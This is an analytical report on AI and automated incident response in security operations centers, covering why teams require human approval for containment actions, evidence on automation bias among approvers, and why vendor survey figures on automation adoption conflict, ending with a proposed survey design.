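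MDR firms have begun using AI for some of this work, which makes the distinction harder for outsiders to see. Sophos (2026) reports that AI closes 52% of its MDR cases without human intervention, within limits that its analysts keep adjusting. According to Futurum Group's *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, the figure comes from twelve months of live operation. AI handles the many cases with clear limits, while analysts stay involved in high-stakes decisions.

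The 52% is a share of cases, not of customers. Sophos says that all 40,000 of its MDR customers are on the same AI-based model, so there is no opt-in rate for the model itself. The figure also covers more than containment actions. Sophos describes it as a measure of all the work that AI completes, and AI can close a case as harmless. If nine in ten of the cases that AI closed were harmless, AI would have dealt with a real threat in only about 5% of all cases. The share of customers in Authorize mode and the share of host isolations that software started would make this clearer, but Sophos does not appear to have published either.

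Sophos and Trend Micro are two of many such firms. Others, including Expel, Red Canary, Arctic Wolf, Rapid7 and ReliaQuest, may offer different terms or publish their own opt-in rates.

### Comparing customers who automate with those who do not

Vendors also use their records to argue that automation works. Microsoft justified changing its default in 2021 partly by reporting that, over the previous year, organizations with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers at lower levels of automation. The setting probably caused some of this difference, since malware stays in place if nobody approves its removal, but the comparison cannot show how much.

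For most of that year, approval was the default even for new customers, so many of those with full automation must have chosen it. Companies that change such a setting probably differ from companies that keep the default. They may have more skilled staff, better detection or more computers. Customers with more computers usually have more malware to remove, and Microsoft did not say whether it had adjusted for this. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if large companies with busy SOCs preferred to approve actions themselves.

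An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 100 companies have well-staffed SOCs and contain an attack in 20 minutes, while another 100 have thinly staffed SOCs and take 120 minutes. Automation does not change either group's containment time, but 80 of the well-staffed companies have switched it on, compared with 20 of the others. Companies with automation then take 40 minutes on average, and companies without it take 100. A vendor could truthfully report that customers who automate contain attacks two and a half times as fast, even though the difference comes entirely from staffing.

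Microsoft also wrote that it had seen thousands of cases in which fully automated organizations contained threats, while companies left at the Semi level remained at high risk as actions waited for approval. These cases all favor full automation, and to weigh them a reader would need to know how often fully automated organizations suffered damage anyway and how often companies at the Semi level approved the action in time.

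Comparing customers who joined before and after Microsoft changed its default would be a fairer test. Tenants created in July 2020 required approval by default, while those created in September started with full automation. Few companies would have timed their purchase around this setting, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If the September group removed clearly more malware per computer over the following year, the default would be the most likely reason. Microsoft should have the data but does not appear to have published such a comparison.

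The 40% figure is still quoted without its date. Microsoft's documentation attributes it to data from "the past year", in almost the same words as the January 2021 announcement. Everywan found the figure there in August 2026 and repeated it as a finding about the past year, while warning that it came from a vendor. The figure almost certainly describes customers in 2020, before most of the current defaults existed.

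Selection can also occur among cases. Sophos reports that its automated response takes 89 seconds from when a case is created, but this figure covers only the cases that AI resolves. Those are mostly well-defined, and analysts handle the rest. If Sophos sent more of the difficult cases to its analysts, the AI's average time could fall and the analysts' average could rise, even if both took as long as before on any given case.

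## Why respondents hold some actions for human approval

Security teams give four main reasons for requiring human approval for some response actions: the alert may be wrong, the action may disrupt the business, nobody may be able to explain or audit the decision, and the automation is expensive to build. Most surveys cover barriers to AI or automation in general, not why teams hold a particular action for approval. In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, for example, the top barrier was regulatory concern about data privacy and AI model training, which Kohgadai reports at 44%. That concern is a reason not to send security logs to an AI vendor at all, and it doesn't explain why a team that already uses AI lets it quarantine a file but not disable an account.

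### The alert may be wrong

In the same survey, 32% named AI's accuracy compared with human investigation as a barrier. Prophet also asked AI users how often the AI's verdict matched what an experienced analyst would conclude. Of these users, 30% said at least 90% of the time, 44% said 70% to 89%, and 22% said 50% to 69%. The median organization received about 100 alerts a day, so at 80% agreement its analysts would disagree with about 20 verdicts a day, though the analysts may be wrong in some of those cases.

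Given such a record, many teams check every AI verdict. Among Prophet's AI users, 57% had a person do so before closing the alert. Respondents could give several answers, and 40% had senior analysts check a sample, 19% relied on the vendor's own accuracy figures, and 5% had no formal process. The 57% figure covers closing alerts, not containment, so a team could let software purge a phishing email at once and still have an analyst review the verdict before closing the case.

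Bromiley reports that in the 2026 SANS AI survey, 65% said AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. Heavy users have more chances to be misled, so a high count does not necessarily mean a bad tool. Accuracy records would help teams judge the tool, but only 37% tracked precision, 25% tracked the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17% tracked its false-positive rate. Without those figures, a team has little basis for deciding whether it still needs human approval.

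Many respondents do not trust AI even with mild actions. Arctic Wolf, an MDR firm, surveyed 1,350 security and IT decision-makers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026) reports that only 53% trusted AI with narrowly defined actions, such as blocking a malicious IP address at a firewall, and attributes this to concern about false positives. But 72% believed that AI is better than people at identifying threats. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least 19% held that belief and still did not trust AI with such actions, which suggests that accuracy is not their only concern.

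### The action may disrupt the business

This reason applies most directly to containment, but none of these surveys gives a percentage for it, so the best evidence comes from interviews. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations about large language models (LLMs). One SOC manager worried that a wrong verdict could block a legitimate partner's domain or isolate a critical server. The same manager had seen an LLM repeatedly flag the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule.

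The analysts disagreed about whether to automate response. One considered automated actions too risky. Another thought acting late was more dangerous and said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Both could be right about different accounts, since an overnight lock that an employee may not even notice would stop a payment system from making payments that night.

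In a sponsored article for Cybersecurity Dive, Tines uses an example to explain why teams automate detection more than containment. A security operations center detects suspicious activity on a service account that supports payment processing, and an AI agent recommends disabling the account. The activity may be an attack, but disabling the account may interrupt payments. Tines argues that even when the agent has correctly identified an attack, the company may never have agreed to let it disable the account.

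The threshold for automatic action set out earlier counts disruption only when the alert is false, but disabling the payment account also causes disruption when the alert is true. The most forceful response to a correctly identified attack can therefore be the worst choice. As an invented example, suppose the AI is certain of an attack that would cost $100,000 if the account were left alone. Disabling the account would cost $200,000 in missed payments. Blocking sign-ins from every computer except the payment server would cost $5,000 and stop the attack nine times in ten, for an average total cost of $15,000.

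The South African security company Cyber Insight (2026) describes a similar dilemma with an account that approves supplier payments. Suspicious activity appears shortly before a payment run, and the company must choose whether to block the session, disable the account or leave it active. A better detector would help establish whether an attacker is present, but the company would still have to decide how many late payments to accept to stop one.

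Three other things have to be in place before software can make that choice alone:

- **Agreed conditions.** The security team does not own the payment service, so it needs the service's owner to accept the possible loss in advance. They might agree that software may disable the account on its own except during a payment run, when it must ask. Tines adds that the agreement has to cover incomplete evidence and an approver who cannot be reached, and warns that "silence should not become accidental permission". Sophos's MDR customers can make silence count as permission, but only by choosing that option beforehand.
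- **A record of what the account does and who owns it.** Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, points out that the same suspicious activity calls for different measures on an employee's laptop, a backup server and a system that handles payments. Software needs to know the machine's purpose, its connections to other systems and the consequences of stopping it. In many companies nobody has written this down.
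- **A way back.** SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* recommends asking how hard a wrong response would be to undo, rather than how serious the alert is. For the payment account, undoing the action means resending the failed payments as well as enabling the account again.

Better accuracy does not automatically remove the need for approval. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an AI system for sorting alerts that reduced the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1% on a benchmark built from public data. Its developers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions. Their published scores imply that about 95% of the alerts the system flagged were real attacks. That might be enough for purging emails, but it is below the 99% precision that Microsoft requires for automatic isolation.

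### Nobody can explain or audit the decision

Explainability was the second most common barrier in Prophet's survey, at 41%. In the SANS survey, the most common integration challenge was transparency and trust in AI decisions, at 40%. The previous year, it was connecting AI to existing systems.

Darktrace's survey links explainability to autonomy most directly. In it, 92% of respondents said they could trust a defensive AI tool only if they understood how it reaches its decisions, and 74% said they were limiting what AI may do in their SOC until explainability improves. Yet 89% also said they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 63% reported good visibility but were still limiting AI until explainability improves.

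One possible reason is that analysts may be able to read a tool's explanation but not check it. For example, a tool may cite "unusual lateral movement" as the reason for isolating a host without showing which connections were unusual. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit that they do not understand their own tools. The 74% could include teams that agreed they were waiting for better explanations but would have required approval anyway.

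The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted both reasoning and sources so that they could verify an assessment. Some doubted that this would help. One engineer warned that an LLM can argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and an analyst had found that LLM citations were not always reliable. An explanation can therefore make an approver more willing to accept a mistake.

Explanations also matter after an incident, when someone has to answer for the decision. A CISO in the interviews asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for an LLM's mistake. A customer whose files an attacker has encrypted will want to know who was accountable, whatever technology was involved. With an approval gate, a named person is accountable for each action, even if that person had only ten seconds to decide.

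Many organizations are unsure whether the intended checks take place. Tines' *Voice of Security 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,813 people, much larger than the one in Cybersecurity Dive. Only 45% were "very confident" that AI outputs go through human checks or other guardrails before anyone uses them in security decisions. The share was 65% in teams with a formal, active AI policy. About half of respondents had such a policy, which implies a share of roughly 25% among the rest. Teams that write policies are probably better organized in other ways too, so the policy may account for only part of the difference.

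### The automation is costly to build

The most common complaints about automation in general concern work and money. In the SANS Institute's 2024 survey on automation, 68% of respondents said the engineering effort to deploy and maintain automation was one of the most challenging attributes of SOAR, ahead of software costs (48%) and immature or poorly defined processes (40%). Reasons for not automating included lack of budget (42%), lack of technical skills (41%) and lack of management support (29%).

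An earlier SANS survey had a similar result, with 55% of incident responders naming the time and resources needed to evaluate and implement automation as the top hurdle (Roddie and Williams, 2023, *2023 Survey*). Budget and the immaturity of SOAR products followed closely.

Even simple actions take effort to automate safely. Isolating a host takes one command, but a playbook also has to match the alert to the right machine, check whether that machine is on an exception list, confirm that the isolation worked, tell the employee, open a ticket and provide a way to release the machine. About 59% of the organizations in the 2024 survey used more than ten security tools, and an update to any of them can break a playbook. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025* (2025), 59% of respondents said they spend too much time or effort maintaining tools and associated workflows, and 51% said their tools do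 not integrate well.

Some of the missing work is organizational. Splunk also found that 24% lacked an established incident response process. Without one, a team has not decided how to disable accounts, so it cannot automate that action.

### How much is distrust and how much is unfinished work

Survey results appear to conflict on whether trust or effort is the main obstacle, in large part because respondents were asked about different things. The table lists the leading answers to each question.

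| Source | Question about | Trust, privacy and compliance | Cost and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai, 2026 | Barriers to AI in the SOC | Privacy 44%, explainability 41%, accuracy 32% | Cost 36%, integration 35% |
| Bromiley, 2026 | Challenges in integrating AI | Transparency and trust 40%, judging vendors' efficacy 38%, hallucination 34% | |
| Tines, 2026 | Barriers to effective automation | Security or compliance 35% | Budget 32%, integration 31%, legacy systems 30%, skills 29% |
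| SANS Institute, 2024 | Reasons for not automating | | Budget 42%, skills 41% |
| Roddie and Williams, 2023 | Top hurdle to automation | | Time and resources 55% |

Respondents emphasize trust when asked about AI, and time, money and skills when asked about automation. This may be because a conventional playbook follows rules the team wrote, so it behaves predictably but takes a long time to build. An AI agent can be quicker to set up but harder to predict. However, the surveys also offer different answer choices, and those about AI are more recent, so the pattern is only suggestive.

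Several years of surveys by ThreatQuotient, a security vendor, show no steady trend in trust in automation. Digitalisation World's *ThreatQuotient publishes 2022 State of Cybersecurity Automation Adoption research report* (2022) reports that 84% of companies had at least some trust in automation's outcomes, up from 59% a year earlier. In 2024, ThreatQuotient reported that 20% did not trust the outcomes, down from 31% in 2023. The leading problems that year were technology, budget and time, according to AAP's *ThreatQuotient Publishes 2024 Evolution of Cybersecurity Automation Adoption Research Report* (2024). But BetaNews' *Security teams want automation but 96 percent face problems implementing it* reports that lack of trust was again one of the main problems in the company's next survey, of 750 senior professionals. The growing use of AI in automation may have revived the doubts, though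 differences in wording could also explain the change.

Actions that nobody has automated are different from actions that software has prepared and a person must approve. Unfinished work is a good explanation for the first group, because organizations want much more automation than they have. About 80% of respondents in the 2024 SANS survey aimed to automate at least half of their incident response, and only 19% in the Tines survey thought the business case was unclear.

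Unfinished engineering does not explain well why organizations require approval. In Darktrace's survey, 70% of respondents said AI could act with human approval. If the software can isolate a host once an analyst clicks "approve", someone has already connected the tools, and removing the click would take little engineering. Microsoft's automatic isolation is on by default, so a customer who switches it off has made a choice about risk.

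Respondents may hold some actions for human approval because their organizations haven't assembled the information that automation needs. About half of the practitioners in the interview study blamed unreliable AI output on missing context, and one engineer blamed "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". A team that has no record of which accounts support payments is right not to let software disable accounts without approval. It would give distrust as its reason, but an accurate inventory might do more to change its mind than a better model.

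### Whether approvers catch the machine's mistakes

An approval gate is useful only if the approver sometimes rejects a bad proposal. Critics say that people under time pressure tend to accept whatever the software recommends, which is known as automation bias. In Rapid7's 2026 survey, 41% of practitioners were actively worried about over-reliance on AI. In the interviews, participants in almost every session rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, and a few admitted that they did not always verify an LLM's output. A SOC manager said that after the tool has worked well for a while, people skip one review because it is easier, then keep skipping reviews until the LLM is making decisions without anyone noticing.

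Antipov's article, published in October 2026, opens by reporting that analysts who were told by an AI that activity was safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts without the AI. The figure almost certainly comes from a Microsoft experiment that *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes in detail.

Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 outside security analysts to judge whether emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious. Each analyst reviewed 25 emails. A control group of 52 saw them in random order with no AI. Another 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know an AI had sorted them. Analysts earned between $35 and $85 for a good-faith effort, depending on speed and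 accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email counted four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless one.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes in its verdicts. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious, each with a false explanation. Bono told the analysts in the AI group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

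| Agent's verdict | Mistake by the analyst | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Treated a harmless email as an attack | 54% | 48% |

The "three times" figure comes from the first row, though the ratio is closer to 2.7, based on about 26 of 56 analysts with AI and 9 of 52 without. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but the order of the emails may have contributed. Analysts with AI saw this email after all the ones the agent had flagged, so they may have expected the rest to be harmless. A comparison with the group that saw the same order without verdicts could show how much this mattered, but Bono compares results on the planted mistakes only with those of the control group.

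For containment, the second row matters more, because approvers normally review proposals based on a "malicious" verdict. The difference in that row was six percentage points and not statistically significant. The experiment is too small to establish Bono's conclusion that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points in the analysts' favor to 25 points against them.

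It also shows that an independent reviewer can still be a weak check. Suppose software proposes purging 100 emails, 80 of them malicious, and approvers perform like the analysts with AI, who confirmed 88% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. The approvers would stop about nine of the 20 wrong purges but also reject about ten of the 80 correct ones. This is a bad trade for email, because a phishing message left in a mailbox usually does more harm than a legitimate one in quarantine. Preventing nine mistakes could easily be worth ten delayed responses if the proposals were to disable payment accounts, although nobody has tested whether analysts would perform the same way on accounts.

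### Other evidence on reliance

Experiments outside security show that people can rely on an AI too much or too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares students at the US Military Academy with the general public on a task in which an AI sometimes contradicted the participant's first answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people in both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. An approver with the same habits would delay good responses more often than approve bad ones.

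People also seem to review more carefully when they know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found strong bias used online workers with no stake in the result.

In a randomized experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen that takes one click to approve but requires a written reason to reject would probably have the same effect.

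*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) offers somewhat more encouraging evidence from a working SOC, where an AI companion drafted verdicts for analysts. On seven tickets, the companion judged the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the companion, which had reported known malware on a computer when the alert only linked to a page about it. The analysts were willing to overrule the software, but the seven disagreements don't show how often they accepted a wrong draft, because accepting a draft produces no disagreement.

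### Whether approval comes too late

A careful approver can still be too slow. In Prophet's survey, an alert waited 55 minutes on average (median 23 minutes) before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation then took about 75 minutes on average. Kohgadai compares the investigation time with the security company CrowdStrike's finding that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to spread from the first computer they compromised, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Analysts may review a request to approve a prepared isolation before other alerts, so the average approval could take much less than 55 minutes, but it could hardly take less than 27 seconds.

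Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes an intrusion that Bromiley worked on, in which the attacker went from exploring the network to moving between machines within minutes, probably with the help of AI-written scripts. On-call rotations are planned on the assumption that this stage is slow. Staffing makes the problem worse. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a SANS finding that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts.

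Those who require human approval argue that a fast mistake can be worse than a slow response. The World Economic Forum recommends human oversight of containment where one wrong recommendation could set off failures across production systems, according to Daily Security Review's *WEF*. Attackers may also cause such mistakes on purpose. A SANS research paper by Enriquez, *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), examines how someone could manipulate automated response to disrupt a company's operations. A tool's accuracy on ordinary alerts is weak evidence of how it will perform when an attacker is trying to get a payment account disabled.

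Few advocates of human approval want it for every action. Bromiley advises verifying "in proportion to what being wrong costs you", and SecureWorld would automate reversible, high-volume actions. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that analysts prefer to build trust gradually by delegating low-risk tasks first. Fewer requests would also give approvers more time for each one, which should make them less likely to approve requests without reviewing them.

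Requiring human approval is most justified when the approver has information that the software lacks. Bono's analysts had only the email and its technical details, so they were repeating the agent's work. The owner of the payment service can add that a payment run starts in five minutes, or that the strange sign-ins come from a contractor testing a new server. An analyst without this knowledge or a quick way to reach the owner can do little more than judge the alert a second time.

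Teams can also approve actions before an incident. One analyst in the interview study described a rule that at least two people must approve a playbook before its release. These reviewers can take an afternoon to ask the service owner about payment runs and exceptions, and the playbook can then act within seconds. This works only for situations the reviewers foresaw, so the team still has to decide which unfamiliar cases should wait for a person.

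A SOC could test its own approval step using Bono's method. It would occasionally insert a proposed action it knows is wrong, prevent that action from running, and record whether the approver rejects it and how long the decision takes. If approvers accept most of these planted mistakes, the approval step is adding delay but little protection.

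## Why the figures differ and which can be compared

Recent surveys that seem to measure how many security teams automate their response to attacks report figures of 13%, 14%, 26%, 39% and 43%. These figures conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things among different groups. Even identical figures can measure different things. In *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), 39% is the share of Dropzone AI's respondents who use AI for autonomous investigations. In Bromiley's report for SANS, 39% is the share of respondents who use AI for "automated incident response".

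The last column of the table gives the range in which the true share would probably lie if the respondents were a random sample.

| Figure | Source | What respondents reported | Out of whom | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Lemon, 2025 | Fully integrated automated response, with or without AI | About 300 security professionals | 9% to 17% |
| 14% | Darktrace | AI that can act independently and take some remediation actions | 1,540 people at organizations with at least 500 employees | 12% to 16% |
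| 26% | Tines survey in Cybersecurity Dive | AI used for containment, with or without approval | 70 security leaders and practitioners | 16% to 36% |
| 39% | Dropzone survey in Kelly | AI used for autonomous investigations | Number not given | |
| 39% | Bromiley | AI used for "automated incident response" | 536 people, or the roughly 418 who used AI | About 34% to 44% |
| 43% | Kohgadai | AI that carries out low-risk or medium-risk actions automatically | Probably about 100 AI users | 33% to 53% |

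### Converting Prophet's 43% to Darktrace's base

The 14% and the 43% are closest in meaning, since both count teams that let AI act without approval. Part of the gap may come from the choice of respondents. Kohgadai reports that 40% of Prophet Security's 250 respondents, or 100 people, ran AI in their SOC. Assume that only these 100 answered the question about autonomy, and that nobody else in the sample let AI act on its own. The 43% is then 43 people, and their share of the whole sample is:

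0.40 × 0.43 = 0.172, or about 17%

That is close to Darktrace's 14%, and the difference is well within sampling error. But if all 250 people answered the question, the 43% is already a share of the whole sample and is about three times Darktrace's figure.

Small differences in which respondents and actions are counted would also change the 17%. Another 140 of Prophet's respondents were evaluating or piloting AI. If one in ten of them let it act without approval during a pilot, counting them would raise the total from 43 to 57, or 23%. If ten of the original 43 were thinking only of closing false positives, which changes nothing on any computer or account, excluding them would lower the total to 33, or 13%.

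The match also disappears if both figures cover only AI users, because the comparison is then 43% with 14%. Darktrace's 14% barely changes under this restriction, since 97% of its respondents said AI at least made recommendations in their SOC. The two companies' respondents probably understood "AI in the SOC" differently, perhaps as a dedicated system in one survey and as any AI feature of a security tool in the other. The 17% shows that the surveys could be compatible but does not confirm either one, because different questions can produce similar percentages by chance.

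Figures for AI use in general vary for similar reasons. In the 2026 SANS SOC Survey, 79% of practitioners used AI or machine learning tools. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, carried out for the AI company Crogl, found that 62% of organizations had adopted some form of AI (CIO Dive, 2026). Prophet's figure of 40% is much closer to the SOC Survey's stricter measure, the 36% of practitioners whose SOC had made AI a defined part of its operations.

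### Sampling error

For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the Tines figure, p is 0.26 and n is 70, which gives a margin of about ten points and an interval from roughly 16% to 36%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way from random samples of 70 people would contain the true share. The Tines result is therefore compatible with anywhere from one team in six to more than one in three using AI for containment.

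The difference between two separate samples has a larger margin of error than either figure alone. Full automation in the SANS surveys fell from 16% of about 400 respondents in 2024 to 13% of about 300 in 2025. The margins for these figures are 3.6 and 3.8 points. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of eight points to a rise of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 16% to 13%, SANS would need about 2,200 respondents in each year.

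A change too large to be due to chance may still come from a reworded question. One example is the fall in the share of Lemon's respondents who reacted to threats within seconds.

These calculations all assume random samples, which none of these surveys used. Suppose that 10% of organizations let software isolate hosts without approval, and that their staff are twice as likely as others to answer a survey about automation. About 18% of respondents will then report automatic isolation. With 70 respondents, the interval around 18% is wide enough to include the true 10%. With 1,540 respondents, it runs from 16% to 20% and excludes the true figure, because a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the bias.

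Vendor surveys about unanswered alerts suggest how large these other errors can be, because even on this question of fact their results differ by far more than their margins of error. Crogl's survey implies that organizations fail to investigate 63% of their alerts, Dropzone's figure is 55%, and Kohgadai reports an average of 28%. All three companies sell AI for investigating alerts. The average number of alerts a day was 4,330 in Crogl's survey and close to 1,000 in Prophet's, where the median was about 100. Some of the disagreement may come from averaging, because a few very large SOCs can greatly raise a mean.

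### Who answers

Leaders and practitioners often describe security operations differently, so the mix of roles among a survey's respondents affects its results. In the 2026 SOC Survey, Crowley found that 59% of security executives thought management paid close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs, compared with 32% of practitioners. The executives may have been judging themselves or close colleagues. In Darktrace's survey, most respondents held leadership roles, and executives reported more AI autonomy than analysts did.

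The mix of roles can also change between editions of the same survey. Security managers and directors were among the four largest groups in Lemon's 2024 sample but not in 2025. If managers report more automation than analysts, this could account for some of the fall from 16% to 13%, but probably not all of it. In Darktrace's survey, IT managers were six points more likely than analysts to report high autonomy. With a gap of that size, half the sample would have had to shift from managers to analysts to produce a three-point fall.

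Surveys of individuals also give large employers more weight. A company with 40 people in its SOC has many more chances to appear in the results than a company with two, and several colleagues may answer about the same software. Full automation was most common in large enterprises, so the percentage of respondents who report it is probably higher than the percentage of organizations that use it.

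### How much the wording matters

The clearest evidence that wording affects the figures comes from surveys that asked the same people two similar questions, because differences between respondents can't explain the gap. In Lemon's 2024 survey, the two figures for full automation were 16% and 8%. Darktrace's figures were 48% for AI's impact on containment and 14% for independent action. A change of wording can therefore halve a figure or more than triple it, which is a larger effect than most of the margins of error above.

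"Partially automated" is especially easy to misread, and even careful summaries can misreport it. In the text of Lemon's 2025 report, 66% is given as the share of organizations that used "at least some automated response". But the chart beside it shows 66% with partial automation and another 13% with full automation, so the correct total is 79%.

Because "low-risk" is vague, organizations that gave the same answer in Prophet's survey may also disagree about which actions to automate. A bank that requires approval for every account action and a design studio that locks accounts automatically could both report that they automate low-risk actions.

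Respondents may also leave out actions that they no longer think of as automation. Antivirus software has quarantined files for decades, so someone asked about "automated response" may think only of newer playbooks or AI agents. In Lemon's 2025 survey, 89% used EDR for threat response, yet 15% said they had not integrated automated response. If everyone answered both questions, at least 4% were in both groups, and probably many more. Some of them may have to start every EDR action by hand, but others probably have software that quarantines malware automatically and didn't count it. General questions about automation therefore probably undercount file quarantine more than host isolation, which is newer and harder to overlook.

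### Sponsors' interests

A sponsor can affect a survey through its choice of questions and answer options, and through the results it publicizes. Prophet Security's *State of AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026) describes its survey as "vendor-neutral" research that ViB conducted independently. An outside firm can keep the sponsor out of data collection, but the sponsor still has an interest in how people read the results, and Prophet's marketing director wrote the published summary.

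SANS Institute told potential sponsors in its sales sheet, *2024 Detection & Response Survey* (2024), that working with SANS instructors would "drive credibility". The most expensive sponsorship package included a two-page product briefing. In one version of the 2024 report, Google's briefing follows Lemon's conclusion. Google highlights three survey results there, about sources of threat intelligence, the quality of detection rules and the order in which teams handle threats. Its product supplies threat intelligence and ready-made detection rules and ranks threats for analysts. None of the results concerns automated response, although the survey devoted a chapter to it. SANS states that such briefings are not endorsements.

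Sponsors can also change a result by shortening it. Rapid7's *2024 SANS Detection and Response Survey* (2024) says that 64% of organizations "have incorporated automated response tools". Those 64% had done so only partially, and another 16% had done so fully. Rapid7's version makes the automation sound more complete than it was and leaves out a fifth of the organizations that had any automation. OPSWAT's *SANS Detection & Response Survey* went further and treated the following year's 13% as a measure of trust.

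Sponsorship can favor either a high or a low figure, so adding or subtracting a few points cannot correct for it. A company that sells autonomous response can present low adoption as an unmet need, or high adoption as a warning to buyers that their competitors are ahead.

### The most reliable comparisons

Comparisons within one survey are usually safer than comparisons between surveys. The same 70 people told Tines whether they used AI for detection and for containment, so any enthusiasm for AI that led them to take part probably raised both figures. The gap between 64% and 26% is too large to be due to chance. Even if as few people as possible gave the same answer to both questions, the interval for the gap would start at about 18 points. The ranking of the two uses is therefore much more certain than the 26% figure.

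Lemon's figures for 2024 and 2025 can reasonably be compared because the question stayed the same, although the samples are too small to show a change of three points. The 13% from 2025 is hard to compare with Darktrace's 14% because the two figures could count different companies. A company whose playbooks isolate hosts without any AI could count only toward the 13%, and one whose AI quarantines files while analysts do everything else could count only toward the 14%.

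The 26% figure and the two 39% figures do not measure the share of teams that allow autonomous action, because a team could count toward any of them without allowing it.

### Plans and later practice

Many surveys also report what organizations intend to do, such as the 91% of Tines respondents who planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. The SANS SOC Survey can be used to check such plans because it asks every year how SOCs are set up now and how they expect to be set up in 12 months. In 2025, Crowley found that 24.2% used cloud-based SOC services and 29.0% expected to within a year. In 2026, 24% still used them and 34% expected to within a year.

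One pair of years is weak evidence because each edition surveyed a different group of about 450 respondents, so a real increase of about five points could have gone unnoticed. But Crowley reports that planned moves to the cloud have exceeded actual moves for three survey cycles in a row, and attributes the gap to unresolved questions about where data may be stored, who will run the new tools and how they will work with older systems. A team that wants AI to disable accounts has similar organizational work to finish, so its plans may also slip.

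Lemon's surveys allow another check that is closer to automated response. In 2024, 48% of respondents were considering advanced machine learning models to automate the steps from detection to response, and 35% already used machine learning for this. At least 13% of respondents were therefore considering it without already using it, but a year later use had risen by only one point, to 36%. The 2024 respondents had not promised to act within a year, so some may have done so later.

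Expectations can also be too vague to check. In 2024, 95% of respondents expected the role of automation to increase at least slightly over the next few years. The share with any automated response was 80% that year and 79% the next, but the role of automation could still have grown, since a company with one playbook can add ten more and still answer "partially". The 91% in the Tines survey is also too vague to check.

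### A better survey

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking a separate set of questions about each action. For host isolation, the set might look like this:

| Item | Example question or answers | Confusion it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Can your software cut an employee's laptop off the network? | Treating isolation and account disabling as one action |
| Mode | Off, recommend only, approval gate, act and allow reversal, act alone | Counting prepared actions as autonomous ones |
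| Approver | Your own staff, an MDR firm, nobody | Overlooking analysts outside the company |
| Scope | On what share of laptops and of servers is this mode active? | Treating a pilot as full deployment |
| Exceptions | Which machines or hours require approval? | Missing the systems that matter most |
| Technology | Antivirus, fixed rule, playbook, AI agent | Leaving out automation that involves no AI |
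| Use | How often did the action run without approval in the past 90 days? | Counting features that never run |

The same set would then cover purging email, quarantining files, ending sessions, disabling accounts and the other actions. The introduction should tell respondents to include actions that antivirus or email software takes by default. Before the survey starts, the researchers should ask a few analysts to explain each question in their own words, which would reveal any disagreement about terms such as "server" or "approval".

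The survey should sample organizations rather than individuals. The researchers would draw them at random from a business register, with enough small and large ones to report separately, and ask each to name the person who manages the relevant settings. About 385 responses would give a margin of error of no more than five percentage points for any single action. Surveying the same organizations again a year later would show which plans they had carried out. It would also allow the researchers to detect small changes with fewer respondents than two separate samples would need.

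The answers then need checking against the products' settings, at least for some organizations. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of 400 organizations say their software isolates laptops without approval. The researchers inspect the settings of 50 randomly chosen organizations that said yes and 50 that said no. They confirm automatic isolation at 40 of the first group and discover it at ten of the second. The corrected share is:

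0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38, or 38%

The correction has its own sampling error, which the researchers would have to report. If they also published the questionnaire, the number of people who answered each question and the anonymized responses, others could check the rest.

Some organizations would refuse an inspection because a list of machines exempt from automatic isolation would be useful to an attacker. The researchers don't need the list, since the organization could itself run a script that reports how many servers are exempt, such as 40 of 200, without naming them.
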